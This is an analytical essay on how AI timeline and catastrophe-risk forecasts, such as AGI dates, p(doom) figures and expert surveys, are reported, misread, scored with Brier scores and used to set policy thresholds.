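In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the medians about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI systems were improving at long coding tasks faster than the group had expected. In August the group moved them slightly earlier again and estimated that real progress was 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

The latest update came on 10 November 2026, after METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the 2027 scenario. Even in their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, they had estimated a less than 4%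 chance of such a speed-up by November.

All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term refers to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

A 35–65% chance is centred on an even bet, but the post's subtitle is "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The subtitle fits the AI researcher milestone, which the authors call likely, better than it fits AGI, but readers confused the two milestones. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) reported the 35–65% accurately, then summarised it in the next sentence as "they predict superintelligence in 2027". A forecaster who gives a 35% chance thinks it probably won't happen that soon.

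Tadepalli himself objects to the size of the number. He argues that METR's evidence is about automating AI research, and does not show that an AI excelling at research will quickly overtake experts in every other field. He also thinks Anthropic has probably given its researchers far more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration without AI's help. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%". A headline writer would put him and AI Futures on opposite sides, although their probabilities may be only a few points apart.

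These forecasts are also conditional on a stated assumption. In August the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. It had not been clear about this before, and some of its authors had been making that assumption while the published materials implied the opposite. Part of the shift in the forecasts between January and August could therefore come from a change in what was being forecast.

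A condition can move a forecast across 50%. Suppose there is a 55% chance that AGI is built by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 20% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out by then. The overall chance is 0.8 × 55%, or 44%.

### Dates without a probability

Many well-known dates for advanced AI come with no probability. According to Fortune (2025), Google considered it "plausible" that AGI would arrive by 2030, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI that surpassed people "in almost everything" within two to three years. In March 2025 Anthropic told the American government that it expected "powerful AI", which it defined as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027.

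Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, estimates what probability the company had in mind. Anthropic's phrase "We expect" sounds like more than 50%, but elsewhere the company and Amodei used phrases such as "could" and "pretty well on track", which might mean only about 25%. The post's author interpreted Anthropic's view as about 50%, and his own estimate was about 6%. He wrote before METR's report, so he may now give a higher figure.

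Anthropic's Brier score depends heavily on what "we expect" meant. If powerful AI does not arrive in time, the score will be 0.81 for a forecast of 90%, 0.25 for 50%, and 0.06 for 25%. If a company never states the number, the company and its critics can each choose the one that suits them afterwards.

The window was also vague, so the post proposes a test. The prediction counts as clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AIs obviously can't do any of three things: automate AI research almost completely, do the same for remote scientific work at a given company in most fields, or do the large majority of remote white-collar jobs. If the prediction fails this test, an observer who had trusted both forecasts equally, and who reads Anthropic's as 50%, should favour the 6% forecast by 0.94 ÷ 0.50, or about 1.9 to 1. If powerful AI does arrive in time, the same observer should favour Anthropic's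 forecast by more than 8 to 1.

### Planning for the 10% date

Some campaigners for a treaty against superintelligent AI think the median date is the wrong one to publish, however clearly people explain it. They propose that the headline date be the one by which AGI has a 10% chance of having arrived, and want governments to treat it as the deadline for preventing a catastrophe. In 2026 they cited a combination of public forecasts that gave AGI about a 10% chance of arriving that year. They argue that if astronomers gave aliens a 10% chance of landing within a year, governments would not wait for the median landing date.

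Their reasoning is sound for any precaution that has to be ready in time. A treaty that takes effect on the median date has a 50% chance of coming too late, while one that takes effect on the 10% date has a 10% chance. In the invented forecast, the 10% date falls around the end of February 2027, almost four years before the median. The gap can be much wider. In 2021 Lifland's view was close to a published forecast that gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060. Anyone who read only the 2060 date would have missed the chance of its arriving at least 24 years earlier.

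A 10% chance is no better than a 50% chance as a threshold for everyone, because the probability that justifies an action depends on its cost and on the harm it could prevent. Training a few government experts costs so little that even a 1% chance of AGI would justify it. Halting a whole industry costs far more, and whether a 10% chance justifies it depends on how dangerous AGI would be.

Loose definitions can also easily distort small probabilities. One of the forecasting questions the campaigners relied on was about "weakly general" AI, defined as a system that could pass a Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a test of language understanding, and play an old video game. A sceptic objected that a company could build such a system without it being general or dangerous. If some of the early probability is for a weaker kind of AI, the date by which the dangerous kind has a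 10% chance of arriving is later than it appears.

A 10% date will also pass without advanced AI nine times in ten. Because winner-picking is so common, forecasters would probably lose credibility each time such a date passed, as one group risked doing with 2027, which it had called only the most likely year. Changing the headline year from 2030 to 2027 would still leave readers with a misleading date.

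Preparing only for an early arrival can leave people unprepared for a late one. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events come in 2027 and has no fallback. Research that needs ten years to produce results is useless if AGI comes in 2027, but in the invented forecast there is about a 50% chance that it will have at least five years.

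A forecaster can meet both sides' concerns by giving three dates: "I give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by early 2027, a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and a 20% chance of not arriving by the end of 2040." A treaty negotiator can use the first figure, and a pension fund can use the last.

The median date also matters less to planning than the arguments about it suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of AIs more competent than any human expert arriving before 2029 at more than 50%, and the researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20%. They agreed that either figure was high enough for the world to need a serious plan.

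### When a median date passes

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and it does not arrive. Her Brier score for that date is 0.25, the same as if it had arrived, so the miss does not on its own show that she forecast badly. The other dates in her forecast are more informative. If AGI has not arrived by her 20% date, she scores 0.04, and if it has not arrived by her 80% date, she scores 0.64.

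A rival forecast for the same date makes the outcome more informative. Erdil gave a 20% chance that the AI he and Kokotajlo discussed would arrive before 2029, and Kokotajlo's forecast can be treated as exactly 50%. If the AI hasn't arrived when 2029 begins, that outcome will have been 1.6 times as probable under Erdil's forecast (0.80 ÷ 0.50), so someone who had trusted the two equally should then favour Erdil by 62 to 38. If it has arrived, the outcome will have been 2.5 times as probable under Kokotajlo's forecast, and the same person should favour Kokotajlo by 71 to 29.

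The forecaster should also move her date later, perhaps by more than people expect. Her forecast put 30 of the remaining 50 percentage points between 2031 and 2040, so the chance of AGI by 2040 is now 30 ÷ 50, or 60%. If those 30 points were spread evenly over the decade, her new median is in the spring of 2039. This eight-year shift follows from the forecast she already published, so she hasn't changed her mind, though an observer might accuse her of moving the goalposts.

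A smaller version of this happens every year. If 2026 passes without AGI and she learns nothing else, her probability of AGI by the end of 2030 falls from 50% to 42 ÷ 92, or about 46%, and her median moves to the spring of 2032, so a small slip each year is normal. The slip in Kokotajlo's median during 2025 was too large to be explained by the passage of time alone, since a forecast centred on 2028 gives only a small chance of AGI within nine months. He attributed it to progress being somewhat slower than in the scenario.

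Forecasters can also become less certain over time. The AI Futures Project said that another year of data should reduce its uncertainty on average, but could increase it if AGI began to look further away, because the remaining probability would then spread over more years.

Forecasts of advanced AI can be partly checked before their median dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on AI benchmarks, and those predictions can be checked within a year. A missed benchmark forecast doesn't always count against the same person's AGI date, because some people expect rapid benchmark gains but late AGI. They think benchmarks are weak evidence of when AGI will arrive.

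Several uneventful periods in a row are much stronger evidence against a forecaster than a single one. Suppose a forecaster says "50% within three years", and repeats this each time the three years run out. If her forecasts were right, the probability of five uneventful periods in a row would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If a sceptic who said 10% each time were right, it would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. After those 15 years, the evidence favours the sceptic by about 19 to 1.

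## Using probabilities of AI catastrophe in policy

On 26 November 2026 Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, published an open letter to his family on X. He wrote that without "a substantial deliberate slowdown of frontier AI development", the chance of humanity being destroyed or disempowered before the end of 2030 was "similar to that of a coin toss". *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) quoted the whole sentence and added that Jurkovic presented the numbers as his own assessments and had acknowledged seeing higher risks than many of his peers.

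Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) left out the condition that there be no slowdown. Faisal's full headline included "Without a Slowdown", but it referred to survival instead of humanity being "destroyed or disempowered". Jurkovic's forecast implies a better than even chance of survival, because it also covers outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future.

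As with forecasts of AGI dates, removing the condition changes the number. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown, and the risk would then be 10% instead of 50%, the overall risk is

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%

Someone who holds these views agrees with Jurkovic's coin toss and still thinks humanity will probably come through.

Suppose a forecast gives a 50% probability of AI catastrophe without a slowdown. A government deciding whether to impose a slowdown also needs to know the probability with one. If that is 45%, slowing down reduces the risk by 5 percentage points, but if it is 10%, the reduction is 40 points.

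### Events, dates and conditions

P(doom) is a common informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people use it to mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Scribner gives Dario Amodei's estimate as 10–25% for a catastrophic outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives Amodei's estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which is a more specific and more severe event than a catastrophic outcome.

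The institute has two sets of forecasts of its own. One comes from a panel of AI experts it surveyed in May and June 2026. The other comes from a dashboard, launched in September, that shows the median forecast of four leading AI models.

| Forecaster | Probability | Event | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | about 50% | humanity destroyed or disempowered | end of 2030 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
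| Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade | none stated |
| Amodei | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome | none stated | none stated |
| Expert panel | 0.3% | AI-caused catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity | 2030 | none |
| Expert panel | 2% | the same | 2050 | none |
| AI dashboard | 0.47% | the same | 2030 | none |
| AI dashboard | 6% | the same | 2050 | none |

Jurkovic's figure is more than a hundred times the panel's and the dashboard's for 2030. Some of that gap comes from differences between the questions. An AI takeover that killed few people would count for Jurkovic but not for the panel, and the panel's forecast includes futures in which governments slow AI down. But these differences can't explain all of the gap. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that when the institute asked its experts to assume rapid progress,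 meaning AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, their median forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 was still only 1%.

A group's forecast can be above or below 50% depending on which event it is asked about. The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. They put the chance of a tenth of humanity dying at 2%. A headline such as "Experts think AI disaster more likely than not" would be accurate about the first event but badly misleading about the second.

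Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland also set a fairly low bar for catastrophe when they questioned 272 experts. They counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted to reduce them. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or of mass harm "that could kill millions", although financial losses without any deaths would also have qualified.

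Retellings can also change a forecast's date. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gave no date for Hubinger's forecast. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him correctly but then restated the forecast as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over the decade from September 2026 is about 4.4% by the end of 2030. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (September 2026) also attached 2030 to a 10% chance, although its subheading gave the complement, an almost 90% chance that humans would still exist.

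People who repeat a forecast can drop its caveats as easily as its dates. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop neural networks, told CNN that his estimate was 10–20%, and that anyone who gives such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Faisal reported that Hinton had said there was a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, but left out this caveat.

Even a precise definition can mislead people who only follow the news. The institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This was not the forecast event, because Anthropic had already released the models, but many people would say it was.

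### When "half" becomes the risk

Readers can also mistake a share of researchers for a probability. The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction usually comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Depending on the question's wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a chance above 10% to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% on most wordings and 10% on one, according to the *FAQ* by AI Impacts, which organised the survey.

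The claim began to spread after an earlier round of the survey. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a 2023 critique, quotes the campaigner Tristan Harris and the physicist Max Tegmark, who both included the 10%. But the critique's own heading shortens the claim to "Half of AI researchers believe AI will kill us". Because the heading omits the 10%, a reader could easily mistake "half" for a 50% risk.

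A policymaker can't work out researchers' average estimate from the statement that half of them give at least a 10% chance of AI catastrophe. If 50 researchers say 10% and another 50 say 1%, the statement is true and the average is 5.5%. The average could be as low as 5%, if half say 10% and the rest say 0%, or almost 55%, if half say 100% and the rest say just under 10%. On the survey's main question, it was 16.2%.

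Critics have also attacked the survey itself. In the earlier round, the organisers contacted 4,271 researchers, 738 responded, and only 149 answered one much-quoted version of the question. The organisers reply that respondents gave similar answers to a second, similar question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a suspicion that funders who worry about existential risk influenced the questions. These are reasons to doubt the 5% even when it is quoted correctly.

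Some surveys do produce a near-even answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard almost the same question, and the median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band. The researchers point out that the audience had chosen to attend, that the survey question added the word "unimpeded", and that AI had advanced in the two years since the larger survey. Some people may also have ticked the middle band to mean that they didn't know. A newspaper could therefore truthfully report that a survey put the risk at about 50%, although the respondents were interested enough in AI risk to attend an event about it.

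*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Those researchers need not think a catastrophe is more likely than not, since someone who puts the risk at 5% may still think a slowdown is justified.

### Which disagreements change a decision

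Suppose a safety measure costs 1, a catastrophe would cost 100, and the measure reduces the probability of catastrophe, *p*, by a tenth of its value. The measure saves an average of 0.1 × *p* × 100, or 10*p*. It is worth adopting when 10*p* is more than 1, so the action threshold is 10%.

| Probability of catastrophe | Average saving | Saving minus cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | −0.8 | reject |
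| 10% | 1.0 | 0 | either |
| 25% | 2.5 | +1.5 | adopt |
| 45% | 4.5 | +3.5 | adopt |
| 55% | 5.5 | +4.5 | adopt |

Two advisers who put the risk at 45% and 55% should both recommend the measure, so the minister doesn't need to settle which of them is right. Advisers who put it at 2% and 25% should disagree about the measure, so it is worth finding out why their estimates differ. They may be forecasting different events.

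The general formula is

action threshold = cost ÷ (harm × share of the risk removed)

The share of the risk removed matters as much as the cost. If the measure removes only 2% of the risk, its threshold rises to 50%. The advisers who estimate 45% and 55% then disagree about the measure, but a wrong choice at either estimate loses only 0.1 on average. If the harm is 10,000 instead of 100, as it might be for someone who counts future generations, the threshold for the original measure falls to 0.1%. The measure would then be worthwhile even at the expert panel's estimate of 0.3% by 2030.

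Public debate is mostly about *p*, the probability of catastrophe, but forecasters can also estimate the share of that risk a policy would remove. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They also estimated how that risk would change if AI systems gained certain abilities, and if governments or companies adopted certain safeguards. A minister can compare the forecasts with and without a safeguard to see how much risk forecasters expect it to remove.

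A government can also use conditional forecasts to decide what to watch for. The expert panel put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. A measure with a threshold of 3% is therefore worth adopting only if progress is rapid. If the government can prepare the measure cheaply now and adopt it quickly later, it can wait to see how fast AI improves. If the measure would take years to set up, waiting could make it useless.

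Whether faster scientific progress is worth its risks can depend on whose forecasts policymakers believe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of faster progress against the dangers of new technology. The annual extinction risk derived from domain experts' forecasts was 143 times the risk derived from superforecasters' forecasts. The author argues that people who expect humanity to have a long and prosperous future would probably reject faster science if it endangered that future.

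Some proposals would write a threshold into law. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes that an outside body build AI forecasting models that can read the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each model would independently forecast dangerous events, such as a biological disaster following a model's release, over periods of one to twelve months, and the forecasts would trigger regulation. A 50% trigger would be far too high for a disaster on that scale. With any single threshold, companies just below and just above it would face different rules despite having almost the same risk, so the regulator might do better to tighten the rules in steps. Nuclear and aviation regulators combine probabilities with fixed rules against outcomes they consider unacceptable.

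### Whom to believe

A forecast of human extinction from AI is almost impossible to score, because nobody would be alive to score it if it came true. Jurkovic's forecast also could not be scored if governments imposed a slowdown, because its condition would not have been met.

If 2030 ends with neither a slowdown nor a catastrophe, that outcome will have been about twice as probable under a 0.3% forecast as under Jurkovic's 50% (0.997 ÷ 0.5). Someone who had trusted both forecasts equally should then favour the lower one by 2 to 1. For forecasts of 10% and 1%, the ratio would be only 1.1 to 1. The result will therefore be weak evidence of who was right, and a government needs to choose long before it is known.

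The best test of whether to trust whoever was right about earlier AI progress comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute scored those 38 in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

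Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened, and the likelihood ratio in the experts' favour.

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition maths problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| AI's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
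| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Multiplied together, the four ratios favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But rapid progress in language models drove all four results, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A single result would favour the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

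Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate over the full set of 38 questions, which included bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended current trends.

The institute then checked whether forecasters with better short-run accuracy gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so a minister could not have used the accuracy scores to choose between a 20% forecast and a 0.1% one.

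Skill may still matter, since a modest link could have gone unnoticed with only 38 questions. Skill at predicting AI progress may also be the wrong skill, because a person can expect very powerful AI soon and still think people will control it.

Expertise is also hard to use as a guide to these probabilities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. Knowing little about safety may make experts less worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study it.

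Discussion doesn't seem to settle the question either. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. After their discussions, the concerned participants, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. If a government used a 10% threshold, the two groups would give it opposite advice.

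The dashboard of AI forecasts has the same problem. The institute reports that an AI model matched superforecasters on its ForecastBench benchmark in July 2026, but that benchmark used questions that resolve quickly. The four models on the dashboard estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 at between 1.5% and 7.5%, a fivefold range.

In the tournament, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual forecast. When an official has to use a number, the median of a varied group is a better starting point than the p(doom) of whichever person is in the news. There will be more evidence on whether the experts or the superforecasters were more accurate in 2030, the deadline for a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. The experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he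 says so by then, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

### Should these numbers inform policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not use probabilities of AI catastrophe at all. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, as car insurers do, or to a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts. Neither exists for extinction by AI, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

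They also argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't make their estimates of AI catastrophe more credible. If someone who had called many elections correctly announced that aliens would land within a year, their election record wouldn't convince anyone. They suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could change the world are more likely to work on it, and because giving a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause.

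One of their arguments compares two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that the second never goes below 1%, so she exaggerates every rarer risk. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would need to make about a trillion forecasts before the first was 95% likely to have the better Brier score. That figure assumes the two forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 would be enough. Nobody has a record that long either, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion holds for tiny risks.

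It doesn't hold for a number like Jurkovic's. A forecaster who gave 50% to events that really had a 2% chance would stand out after a handful of them, but there aren't a handful of comparable events to score Jurkovic on.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument about legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's gut feeling that catastrophe is 10% likely is a poor one, especially if the restrictions burden particular groups, such as people who depend on openly released AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts as research, or to companies using them for their own decisions.

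An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus replied that everyone already makes claims about the future, and that a number is clearer than a word such as "negligible", which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves had used for a risk. A number can also change as news arrives. On 15 December 2021 the Metaculus community gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The forecast was 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were writing that an invasion probably wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February.

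Readers learned more from this near-even forecast than from a confident article. But wars have happened many times, and the outcome was known within weeks, so the example is weak evidence that forecasts of extinction are reliable.

The reply makes a better point about how forecasts reveal disagreements. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, another puts it at 10%, and a large AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the power grid. The first person thought such an attack very unlikely, so she should raise her estimate a lot, while the second expected one and should hardly move. A government that asks both beforehand how they would react can learn which events should change its policy. This works only if their answers are consistent. In the reply's example, the first person gives the attack a 1% chance and would then raise her estimate to one in a thousand.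 That is inconsistent, because her present estimate must equal the probability-weighted average of her possible future estimates. She could raise it to one in ten thousand at most.

The economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that swapping estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe is a good way to begin a serious conversation about AI. He describes a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't consider whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, so even a perfect forecast wouldn't have helped. He also worries that the estimates draw attention away from other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Shendruk similarly complains that they draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing.

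Harford is right that a government can't learn from a probability what a catastrophe would look like or how to prevent one. Scenarios are better for that, but they don't show whether a measure is worth its cost. Harford sees more promise in forecasts of smaller losses, which the institute's dashboard also includes, because people can observe whether those losses occur and may learn something about the larger risks.

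Some official findings describe what AI can do now instead of giving probabilities. Scribner cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. This conclusion covers only current systems, so reading it as a low forecast for 2030 would be a mistake.

The effect of misread probabilities on AI policy must mostly be inferred from other fields. The experiments in which people inflated, ignored or wrongly graded forecasts used elections, weather, sport, investments and military operations. Headlines show that journalists drop conditions, dates and events from AI forecasts, but they don't show what officials then do. Officials may be more careful with a forecast about extinction than with one about football, or less careful because the subject frightens them.

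A government that refuses to use numbers still has to judge the risk. If it rejects the measure that costs 1 and would cut a possible loss of 100 by a tenth, it is acting as though the chance of catastrophe were below 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that those who want to impose a cost should have to justify it, and that without good evidence the government should leave things as they are. The Metaculus employee would answer that leaving things as they are is also a bet. Much of the dispute is about which side should bear the burden of proof, and better forecasting would not settle that.

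The two sides are closer on cheap measures. A measure that costs 0.1 instead of 1 has a threshold of 1%, so it is worth adopting whether the risk is 2%, 25% or 50%. It therefore fits Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that make sense across a range of estimates. A measure that costs 3 has a threshold of 30%. Jurkovic's forecast would justify it but Amodei's would not, so a government considering it has to decide how far to trust each forecast.
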